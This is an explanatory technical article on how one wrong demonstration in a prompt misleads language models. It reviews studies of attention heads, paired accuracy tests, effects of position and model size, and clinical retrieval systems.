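# Attention-head interventions for language models given unreliable examples

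## Examples in a prompt and the attention heads that read them

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the prompt is the text it starts from. Each worked example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its answer. The model has no independent check on the demonstrations and processes wrong answers the same way as right ones, so a single wrong demonstration among several right ones can change the output.

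One proposed remedy for unreliable examples is to intervene on the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier to later parts of the text. An engineer can silence a head, rescale its output or limit which parts of the prompt it reads. When errors have serious consequences and nobody can vouch for the examples, whether intervening is wise depends on what the heads do. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

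Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four such models arithmetic puzzles in which a question mark stands for a hidden operation. One of their prompts, written compactly, contains these lines:

`8 ? 6 = 14`
`3 ? 5 = 8`
`7 ? 2 = 5`
`9 ? 4 = 13`
`6 ? 3 = ?`

The instructions above these lines state that the operation is addition, multiplication or subtraction. Three demonstrations fit addition. The line 7 ? 2 = 5 fits only subtraction, which makes it a corrupted demonstration and the prompt a case of demonstration conflict. The model's answer to the final line shows which rule it followed, since addition gives 9, subtraction gives 3 and multiplication gives 18. Jiao and colleagues count 9 as correct because most of the demonstrations support it. This is a sensible stipulation for an experiment, but nothing in the prompt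 marks the subtraction line as the mistake, and in real data the example that disagrees with the rest is sometimes the only one that somebody checked.

### From the prompt to the answer

The models are transformers, which split the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words, digits) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The residual stream at each position is a running total that starts as this vector. Later components, arranged in layers, each add their output to it. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, or 1,024 heads in all.

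A head at position *i* first works out how much to draw from each position *j* up to and including its own, and then writes a blend of what it drew. In the notation of Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, slightly simplified, with *x* for the residual stream:

$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_q)(x_jW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad o_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_v\Big)W_o$$

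The matrices *W* are fixed once training ends. The product x<sub>i</sub>W<sub>q</sub> is a query and x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>k</sub> is a key; the better the two match, the higher the score for position *j*. Dividing by the square root of d<sub>h</sub>, the size of the head's vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head then multiplies each position's value vector, x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>v</sub>, by its weight, sums the results, passes the sum through the output matrix W<sub>o</sub> and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*. An engineer can change where a head reads, which queries and keys determine, or what it writes, which values and the output matrix determine.

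Each layer also has an MLP, a small network that comes after the heads and transforms the residual stream at each position separately. Information from the line 7 ? 2 = 5 can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through heads, but it can take more than one step. For example, one head can copy information from the third demonstration to the fourth, and a later head can copy it from there to the end.

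At the last position, the model normalises the final residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "9" is one higher than the logit for "3", "9" is about 2.7 times as probable. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Jiao and colleagues told their models to reason in writing before answering and allowed up to 2,048 tokens, so the heads act many times before the final digit appears.

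Suppose a head at the end of the prompt puts an invented weight of 0.6 on the answer 5 and 0.1 on each of the answers 14, 8 and 13. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the 5 also holds information about the 7 and the 2 before it, enough to encode subtraction. The one subtraction demonstration then contributes more to the head's output than the three addition demonstrations combined, because attention doesn't have to weight demonstrations equally. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that each demonstration contributes a task signal, that the signals roughly add, and that the model puts more weight on demonstrations that reveal the task clearly. This weighting helps when some demonstrations are ambiguous, but it offers no obvious protection against 7 ? 2 = 5, which clearly indicates the wrong task.

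### Heads that copy and heads that carry a rule

The best-understood heads that use context are induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes in detail. They complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, they promote B when A appears again. Crosbie and Shutova illustrate this with a text in which "vintage cars" occurs once and "vintage" then occurs again. The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head writes information about the preceding token, so the residual stream at "cars" records that "vintage" came before it. At the second "vintage", the later head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "cars" and raises its logit. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found only 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

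Researchers test whether a head matters by disabling it and seeing how the model's output changes. The simplest method is to set the head's output to zero. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this by zeroing the head's weighted sum of value vectors just before the output matrix, leaving every query, key and attention weight in that layer unchanged. This removes the head's term from the residual stream without changing the stored weights, so the engineer can undo it immediately. Crosbie and Shutova instead replaced the head's output with its average over unrelated text, which removes the information specific to the prompt and may disturb later layers less than zeroing does.

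Their results show that silencing a few heads can sharply reduce accuracy. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to judge, from ten labelled demonstrations, whether a string of four letters repeats a pair, as in "X H X H". The intact model scored 91.3%. Silencing the top 1% of heads by induction score, about ten heads, lowered accuracy to 59.7%, where chance is 50%. Silencing the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered it to 85.9%, so silencing even arbitrarily chosen heads does some harm. Other components also matter. In the smallest of the eight models tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head damaged copying less than removing the MLP in the same layer.

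Copying cannot solve the running example, however, because the tokens that followed earlier equals signs are 14, 8, 5 and 13, and none of them is the answer under any of the three rules. Some component has to carry the operation itself. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced such components in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using sums that are all off by one: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?. In their account, one group of heads registers, at each demonstration's answer, the difference between the sum the model computed and the number shown. A later group reads those records from the final equals sign and writes "add one" into the residual stream, with each head supplying part of the function. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads in the later group with those heads' outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy on the off-by-one task dropped from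 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made almost no difference. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied the related task of adding a constant and traced Llama-3-8B's ability to just three heads.

Researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to learning from examples in a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task as a whole, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two sets hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore silenced induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, accuracy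 fell no more than when they silenced random heads, whereas silencing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two, so part of the drop they measured may come from heads that do both jobs. The drop may also be larger because their letter-pattern tasks suit copying better than most tasks do. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that both kinds of head support the use of context, but removing function-vector heads hurts performance from demonstrations more. A list of induction heads is therefore not enough for suppressing a wrong rule. Jiao and colleagues looked instead for heads that respond to the corruption itself, which they call vulnerability heads and susceptible heads.

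### Three kinds of bad context

Small changes to the running example turn it into different problems. As it stands, its demonstrations contradict one another. Replacing each question mark with a plus sign makes the line 7 + 2 = 5 contradict something the model learned in training, whatever the other lines contain. Correcting that line and inserting a sentence about hospital parking between two demonstrations creates a prompt with irrelevant text, which supports no rule and does harm only if the model picks up words from it.

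When context contradicts training, the model can give the answer supported by either one. The off-by-one sums are a clear example, since the demonstrations agree with each other but contradict arithmetic. Ye and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them moved towards answering 7 to 3+3 as the number of demonstrations grew. That is the right answer for a user who has defined a new operation, but a user who has pasted in a faulty worksheet wants 6 and would be helped by an intervention that weakens the prompt's influence. The case for weakening that influence is even stronger when the text is irrelevant, because the model loses nothing by ignoring it.

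A conflict between demonstrations differs because the rule appears only in the prompt. Jiao and colleagues chose their tasks to ensure this. On the hidden operation, the four models scored 32% to 42% without demonstrations, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the operations, and 83% to 99% with four clean demonstrations. The other task uses invented words. Three demonstrations might pair "zandolex" with purple things and one with a blue thing, and the model must then give the colour. Without demonstrations, the models scored 3% to 8% on this task.

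So the model can get the rule only from the prompt. An intervention that makes it ignore the prompt removes both the wrong rule and the right one, and the model has to guess. A useful intervention has to weaken the influence of one demonstration while preserving that of the others, usually by changing heads that read all of them. This also limits how far earlier findings apply, since much of that research tested false labels on familiar tasks such as classifying text. A model that can classify a film review without examples may recover when an engineer silences the heads that copy false labels. To recover on 6 ? 3, it would need the remaining heads to convey that ? means addition.

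### Where unreliable demonstrations come from

Jiao and colleagues suggest their methods for applications "where demonstration quality cannot be guaranteed", such as systems that retrieve demonstrations from past records. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built one for a Hong Kong hospital's emergency department that assigns arriving patients to one of five levels of urgency. For each patient, it retrieves sections of the official guidelines, along with a few similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits to the same hospital, and gives them to DeepSeek-V3. Wong and Wong assembled the database automatically from routine notes, with no clinician reviewing the labels, and they warn that some retrieved cases "may be mislabeled or incomplete".

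Routine triage labels are wrong fairly often. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the urgency assigned at 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care the patients later needed. They judged 32.2% of the assignments wrong, with 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. The figure is only a rough guide, because the hospitals and the triage scale differ from those in Hong Kong and the nurses could not know what the later record would show. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about one in five sets of four retrieved cases would contain no errors.

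Retrieval still helped: on 236 past visits, the tool matched the consensus of experienced nurses 80.2% of the time, against 54.2% for the same model without retrieval. This test used old records, and the tool had not been used on patients. Triage is a mixed case because the model can also use its own medical knowledge, as the 54.2% shows, and the guidelines. A mislabelled neighbour therefore leaves it with more information to fall back on than a corrupted line does in the arithmetic puzzle. The retrieved cases mattered most in the two middle categories, urgent and semi-urgent, where presentations vary most and the right category is hardest to determine.

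Users also supply demonstrations. A clerk who pastes in a colleague's old classifications passes on any mistakes in them, and a hostile user can plant a false demonstration.

Agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions, can save their own past runs as demonstrations for later tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions by writing code to query hospital records, with four past runs retrieved for each question. A fixed store of 100 runs gave 16.89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 13.04% when the agent saved every run, and rose to 38.86% when it saved only runs whose answers were correct. That filter requires knowing the correct answers, which an operator does not. Filtering by another language model's judgement gave 31.35%, but on a driving task it did worse than the fixed store.

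Deleting a bad record may not remove its influence if an agent has already acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent draws a mistaken lesson from one run, acts on it in the next, and then draws the same lesson again from the record of that second run, even if someone has deleted the original lesson. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account. Their own design discards each lesson after use and keeps only records of the agent's actions, but those records can still contain actions based on a mistaken lesson, and the agent will retrieve them for later tasks.

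## Measuring what one wrong example does to a model

Jiao and colleagues measured the harm from one wrong demonstration using pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains only correct demonstrations. The other is identical except that one demonstration follows a wrong rule, such as 7 ? 2 = 5 among the addition lines. The harm is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt.

The comparison is informative only if the model performs near chance on the task without demonstrations. Otherwise, the test will understate the damage. Correct demonstrations must also clearly outnumber the wrong one, so that there is a defensible right answer. Each demonstration must stand alone and count equally as evidence, so that the experimenter can corrupt one without disturbing the rest.

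### Running the test

For the hidden-operation task, which they call Operator Induction, Jiao and colleagues wrote 60 questions and put four demonstrations before each. They corrupted each of the four positions in turn and ran everything with three random seeds, which gives 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 comparisons. The invented-word task, Fake Word Inference, had 100 questions and therefore 1,200 comparisons. The models always chose the most probable next token, so differences between runs come from the prompts and not from random sampling. If *A*<sub>clean</sub> is the accuracy on clean prompts and *A<sub>p</sub>* the accuracy when position *p* holds the wrong demonstration, the damage at that position is

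$$\Delta_p = A_{\text{clean}} - A_p$$

The drop in accuracy is a net figure. Suppose corruption at one position turns 36 of 180 answers from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, but one answer in five gets worse. Where errors have serious consequences, the share of answers that get worse matters more, and the paired design makes it easy to count.

Ambiguous examples and the method of extracting answers can both distort the count. The line 2 ? 2 = 4 fits both addition and multiplication, so swapping one rule for the other doesn't make the example wrong. The numbers should give a different answer under every rule, as 6 and 3 do. Jiao and colleagues' scoring program looks for a number after a marker that the prompt asks for. If it finds neither the marked number nor another sign of a final answer, it takes the last number in the response. A model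 that reaches its length limit before finishing can therefore be scored on a number from the middle of its working, and experimenters should log such cases separately.

The test is also too small to measure small effects reliably. Each position gets 180 comparisons, but they reuse the same 60 questions. An accuracy near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points with 180 independent questions and about 10 points with 60. Pairing narrows the margin for the difference between two prompts, but a gap of a few points between positions is still weak evidence of a real difference. Even if none of the 720 answers had flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as 0.4%, or higher because the questions repeat. Ruling out a flip rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent comparisons with no flips.

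On most real tasks, a model scores well above chance even without demonstrations. When the model can fall back on its training, as in triage, the experimenter should also record its accuracy without demonstrations. If its accuracy with a corrupted set is lower, leaving the demonstrations out would have been better than trying to repair their effect.

### Misled by the wrong rule

Across all the cases Jiao and colleagues tested, one wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. The largest drop, on Operator Induction, was 58 points. Accuracy fell in all four models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and it still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct.

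This is far from a sensible reading of the evidence. If the three operations are equally likely at the start and each demonstration has a 10% chance of using a wrong operation, split evenly between the other two, then three addition lines and one subtraction line favour addition over subtraction by 324 to 1. With seven addition lines and one subtraction line, the odds are about 34 million to 1. Written reasoning didn't remove the problem, even in the two Qwen3 models, which ran in their extended thinking mode.

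Each corrupted prompt needs to be compared with a clean prompt that has the same number of demonstrations, because that number can also affect accuracy. On clean prompts, Llama-3.2-3B solved 83% of the Operator Induction questions with four demonstrations, 69% with six and 75% with eight. Comparing eight demonstrations containing an error with four clean ones would attribute to the error a drop of 8 percentage points that occurs without it.

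A drop in accuracy could mean that the contradiction leaves the model unable to settle on any rule, or that the model adopts the wrong one. To distinguish these, Jiao and colleagues examined the answers that were right on the clean prompt but wrong on the corrupted one. In Operator Induction, 81% of these wrong answers matched the corrupted operation in Qwen3-4B, and 71% did in Llama-3.2-3B. A model that had no rule and guessed between the two remaining operations would match the corrupted one about half the time, and arithmetic errors would lower that share.

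The shares are well above that, although Jiao and colleagues report them for only two of the four models and don't give the number of flipped answers. A share of 71% could be luck with 20 answers, but that is unlikely with 100. Copying an answer from the prompt also can't explain the failures as well, because it can't produce the 3 that subtraction gives in the running example. The failures therefore look like the correct application of the wrong rule, which gives an intervention something more definite to weaken than random confusion would.

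A model's uncertainty is a poor signal that its prompt is corrupted. Jiao and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen3-4B's next-token probabilities while it reasoned, which is higher when the probabilities are spread over more options. Entropy rose from 0.095 on clean prompts to 0.116 on corrupted ones, a difference about as large as the standard deviation within each group. A threshold on entropy would therefore miss many corrupted prompts and flag many clean ones.

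### Correct demonstrations can also do harm

The corrupted demonstrations described so far differ from their clean partners in following a wrong rule, but changing a demonstration can lower accuracy even when the new version is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, using open models of up to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models read 32 demonstrations and then judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Qiu and colleagues reversed the meaning of some demonstrations, for instance by turning "I can say" into "I can't say" before praise for a film, and changed the labels so that they were still correct.

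Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% without demonstrations, 100.0% with the 32 original demonstrations, and 56.9% with all 32 rewritten. Replacing the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only to 85.6%, so disrupting the prompt explains only part of the loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations makes reversal look like part of the task, and that the model then applies it to ordinary sentences. This explanation fits their results on negated test sentences, where the rewritten demonstrations raised the same model's accuracy from 48.0% to 88.7%.

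They define a demonstration's usefulness separately from its correctness. If *R*(*D*) is the error rate with a set of demonstrations *D*, the usefulness of demonstration *i* is

$$U_i = R(D\setminus i)-R(D)$$

where *D* \ *i* is the set without it. A positive value means that the demonstration prevents errors, and a correct demonstration can have a negative one. An operator can estimate this without knowing whether the demonstration's own label is right, but needs test questions with trustworthy answers.

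Llama-2-7B still scored 98.5% with 8 of the 32 demonstrations rewritten. This result doesn't contradict the damage from one wrong line in eight, because Llama-2-7B could already judge film reviews, whereas the models in Operator Induction could rely only on the prompt. But it shows that the paired test needs another control, a prompt in which a different but correct demonstration replaces the original. Without it, the measured drop mixes the effect of the wrong rule with the effect of changing the wording or the numbers.

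Good demonstrations can also hurt models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models of up to 32 billion parameters on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). For each question, they retrieved similar problems with full solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Every model did worse when given these solutions. One solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on the competition and 1% to 5% on the science questions. Three solutions lowered it by as much as 35% on the competition and 8% on the science questions.

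Wang and colleagues traced the losses to two kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model copied the steps of a similar problem as if it were the same problem. In one case, a worked solution split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18, and the model reused that split for a question about divisibility by 22, which depends on other properties of the number. Other times the model failed to carry over a method that would have helped. For example, given a rule against three occupied chairs in a row, it ruled out even two occupied chairs side by side. The first kind of mistake is a particular risk for retrieval systems, which choose demonstrations because they resemble the question.

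Average accuracy can stay the same while the kind of error changes. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) gave models one correct example of each class and asked them to recognise a certain type of verb phrase. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes too often, while Qwen 2.5 answered no too often. In triage, marking a patient as too urgent has very different consequences from marking them as not urgent enough, so the experimenter should count the two errors separately on both the clean and the corrupted prompts.

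### Position

The same corruption did more damage at some positions than at others in Jiao and colleagues' tests, although every demonstration carried equal evidence. They summarise the unevenness as the variance of the drops across the *k* positions:

$$PB=\mathrm{Var}_{p=1}^{k}\left(\Delta_p\right)$$

A model that weighed demonstrations only by their content would score close to zero. Averaging can obscure a position where a wrong example does far more harm than elsewhere. If the drops at four positions were 2, 3, 5 and 54 points, the mean would be 16, but a system that always put the closest retrieved case fourth would drop 54 points whenever that case was wrong.

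In Qiu and colleagues' film-review experiment, the worst position for rewritten demonstrations varied between models. The table gives accuracy when they rewrote 24 of the 32 demonstrations, chosen at random or as a block from the start, middle or end of the list.

| Model | Random | First 24 | Middle 24 | Last 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.2% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
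| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.0% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude from Llama-2-7B that smaller models are especially sensitive to the demonstrations nearest the question. Their results for other small models don't support this as a general rule, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B performed worst when the changes came at the start. Putting the most trusted demonstrations last would help Llama-2-7B but could harm the other two. Experimenters therefore have to test each position on the model they will use, and test again if they replace it.

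### Whether larger models resist better

Most of these measurements come from small models, so it matters whether the problem shrinks or grows with size. Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, analysed a simplified transformer with one layer and one head that learns to predict numbers from demonstrations. They measured its size by the rank *r* of the matrix that compares queries with keys, which is roughly the number of separate features the head can use. If the smaller of two models already covers every feature the task needs, the larger one, with rank *r*′, has a higher expected squared error:

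$$L(r')-L(r)\approx\frac{r'-r}{M}\left(\lVert s\rVert^2+\sigma^2\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of demonstrations, ‖*s*‖² the strength of the true signal and *σ*² the amount of random error in the labels. The extra features don't help with the task, and they let in more noise. When the smaller model lacks features that the task needs, the larger one gains from covering them, but that gain may or may not outweigh the extra noise.

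Shi and colleagues then flipped a growing share of the labels in 16 demonstrations for familiar classification tasks, using Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models performed better with correct labels, but their performance fell more as more labels were flipped. Shi and colleagues attribute this to small models relying on what they learned in training, which protects them when the demonstrations are false. Models don't have that protection in Operator Induction.

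Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, also studied a simplified transformer, but they measured its size by the dimension *m* of its attention heads. They proved an upper limit on the error *R<sub>ρ</sub>* in the worst case, when the tasks a model meets differ by up to a distance *ρ* from the expected ones:

$$R_\rho\le L_0+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

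*L*<sub>0</sub> is the error without any shift, *d* the number of input features and *N* the number of demonstrations. Larger heads shrink the second term, so the shift that a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of *m*. The proof assumes that a model's sensitivity to the task falls as its heads get larger, and much of the conclusion depends on that assumption. The theorem also covers only shifts in the task, which change all the demonstrations together, so they still agree with one another. It doesn't cover a single demonstration that contradicts the rest, and Shi and colleagues' random label errors are closer to that case.

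Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in tests of 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which a model still labelled items as safe or unsafe with at least 70% accuracy. With four demonstrations, the Qwen2.5 models tolerated 37% at 0.5 billion parameters, 40% at 1.5 billion, 60% at 3 billion and 57% at 7 billion. With eight demonstrations, the 7-billion model tolerated 47%, compared with 59% for the 3-billion model. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1.4 billion.

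The 70% threshold favours models with high accuracy on clean prompts. The larger Pythia model scored 71% on clean prompts, so even a small drop would make it fail, and across all 21 models clean accuracy and tolerance had a correlation of 0.90. Tolerances above 50% are also hard to interpret. When most labels are wrong, a model that follows the majority gets most answers wrong, so a model that stays above 70% must be using prior knowledge of what is safe. Zhang and colleagues also describe a range of flipped labels that ends at 50%, which leaves the values of 57% and 60% unexplained.

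The two sets of experiments are compatible, because a large model can start higher, lose more points and still finish above a fixed threshold. In Qiu and colleagues' results, larger models mostly scored higher. With all 32 film-review demonstrations rewritten, Llama-3.1 scored 66.0% at 8 billion parameters and 100.0% at 70 billion, and Gemma-4 rose from 83.2% at 2 billion to 99.9% at 31 billion. Llama-2 was an exception, scoring 97.3% at 13 billion and 87.6% at 70 billion. These demonstrations were correct and the task was familiar, so the results can't be used to predict how a 70-billion-parameter model would handle 7 ? 2 = 5, which has to be tested directly.

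### Commercial models and clinical tasks

Tests on commercial models suggest that the weakness isn't confined to small open models, though these tests didn't change the rule behind a single demonstration. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) gave four frontier models correctly labelled pictures and asked them to classify another. Three were robust, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% without demonstrations to 12% with four. It could still learn a new rule from the prompt, so being good at learning from demonstrations doesn't reliably protect a model from their side effects.

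*Pigeonholing* (2026) placed mistakes earlier in a conversation and tested whether models still solved problems they had reliably solved without them. Accuracy with the mistakes had no significant link to accuracy without them for GPT-4.1, a moderate link for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger one for Gemini-2.5-Pro. High accuracy on clean prompts therefore gives some reassurance that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-2.5-Pro will stay accurate after mistakes, but none for GPT-4.1.

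The closest clinical evidence comes from *MedICL* (2026), which tested questions about medical images. A system that retrieved the most similar cases answered 33.75% of questions correctly, and 28.10% after the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels in its store of cases. The second figure averages over many prompts that contained no wrong label. If each prompt held six cases and the errors fell independently, about 47% of prompts would have contained at least one wrong label, and the loss on those prompts would have been around 12 points. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested models on medical exam questions and found average losses of more than 30% when misleading context came in a follow-up turn, after the model had answered. Misleading context given with the question had a modest effect. Neither of these two exam-question tests used demonstrations.

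None of these studies tests a frontier model released in 2026 on a prompt with one wrong demonstration among several right ones, and none covers legal work. Anyone planning to use such a model has to run the paired test on it. The test needs only prompts and answers, so a commercial interface is enough, but changing an attention head requires access to the model's internals.

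## Finding the heads that carry a wrong example into the answer

Researchers can trace how a wrong demonstration in the prompt affects the answer if the model is open. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) did this for text classification, first layer by layer and then head by head. Each model was given up to 40 demonstrations in which every label was consistently wrong. For example, all the business stories might be labeled "science" and all the science stories "world". Models can often classify news stories without demonstrations, so the false rule in these prompts conflicted with what the models had learned in training.

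To follow a prediction as it forms, they used the logit lens. This method takes the residual stream *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* at the last position after layer *ℓ* and converts it into token probabilities as if that layer were the final one:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

*W<sub>U</sub>* is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, correct and wrong labels gave similar accuracy in the early layers. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. With wrong labels, a prediction read after layer 16 was more accurate than the model's final answer on all but one dataset.

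The late attention heads caused most of this decline in GPT-J. Setting every head after layer 16 to zero raised its average accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs in the same layers raised it only to 38.0%. Zeroing the late heads didn't help the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, whose accuracy went from 45.2% to 44.4%, a change smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points.

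### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that read the labels of similar earlier examples. Their prefix-matching score compares a head's attention to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input with its attention to all other labels:

$$PM=\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}a(y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i\ne c}a(y_i)$$

Here *a*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) is the attention weight on the label of demonstration *i*, *c* is the class of the new input and *C* is the number of classes. They computed the score on a toy task with three classes (vegetables, sports and animals) and false labels. For example, "tomato" and "garlic" might both be labeled "sport". If the new input is "beet", a head that puts a total of 0.5 of its attention on the labels after other vegetables and 0.1 on the remaining labels scores 0.5 − 0.1/2 = 0.45. A head that puts 0.2 on the labels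 after the inputs of each class scores zero.

Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong labels by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets. For a gap of 28 points, that is a reduction of about 11 points, of which a little over one came from lower accuracy with correct labels and the rest from higher accuracy with wrong labels. On the toy task, the five heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label, whereas sets of five random heads favoured neither. Halawi and colleagues call these heads false induction heads because they attend to false labels and promote them.

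The evidence is weaker for prompts that mix right and wrong labels, which are closer to demonstration conflict. When half the labels were wrong, zeroing the same five heads closed only 15% of the gap on average. It closed 66% on a dataset of poems but widened the gap by 20% on SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Ye and colleagues warn that removing heads that copy false labels may make the model lose useful abilities. They see these heads as similar to the "add one" heads in their own experiments, since both pick up from the prompt a second step that changes the model's ordinary answer. The "add one" heads also help the model shift letters in a cipher and add in base 8. Zeroing heads of this kind to suppress false answers may therefore make the model worse at following unusual but correct instructions.

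### Two rules in one prompt

Stopping GPT-J early helps only if its middle layers already hold the right answer. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The clearest case of later layers overriding a right answer also comes from a familiar task. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B eight demonstrations all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Logit-lens accuracy was nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11 but 0% by layer 14.

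A model has no stored answer of this kind for 6 ? 3. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked for the rule itself, using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the residual stream to detect one piece of information. For each operation and each layer, they trained a probe of the form

$$\hat y=\sigma(w^{\top}h_\ell+b)$$

where *σ* converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. Each operation had 600 training prompts. Half contained no demonstration of it, and the other half contained one, two, three or four. For these tests, they changed the final line of the prompt to ask which operation the question mark represents.

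On clean prompts, the probes gave high confidence only to the correct operation. When one demonstration was wrong, confidence in its operation rose well above the baseline, and confidence in the correct operation also stayed above it. Both signals emerged mainly between layers 5 and 20 and then levelled off.

This result is less informative than it looks, because each probe learned to give a positive reading even when only one demonstration used its operation. A positive reading for subtraction is therefore correct on any prompt that contains 7 ? 2 = 5. It shows that the layer holds information about that line, but not whether the model is treating subtraction as a possible operation for 6 ? 3. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't show when a model uses the information the probe detects, so they used the logit lens for that.

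The lens gave almost no probability to either operation until the late layers. In the last layer, on clean prompts, the average probability was 0.532 for the correct operation and 0.000 for the wrong one. With one corrupted demonstration, it was 0.393 for the correct operation and 0.221 for the wrong one. The two probabilities rose together, and the wrong operation never clearly overtook the correct one. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, the correct answer appeared first and then disappeared.

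These averages could mean that the model gives addition and subtraction similar probabilities on every prompt, or that it strongly favors addition on some prompts and subtraction on others. An intervention would need to shift the probabilities only slightly in the first case, but would have to reverse a large difference in the second.

Jiao and colleagues formed a two-phase hypothesis from the probe and lens results. In the first phase, which they call conflict creation, heads in the early and middle layers introduce the wrong rule alongside the right one. In the second, conflict resolution, heads in the late layers select one of the two rules, sometimes the wrong one.

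A shift from early encoding to late prediction is weak support for this, because it also occurs when no rules conflict. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged words in ordinary questions and then replaced parts of the residual stream with their values from the undamaged text. In five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the replacement had the most effect at the damaged words in early layers and at undamaged positions, especially the last, in later layers. Any transformer has to move information to the last position before it can answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found that the effect of contradictory facts stored in a model's weights became visible only in its last eight layers.

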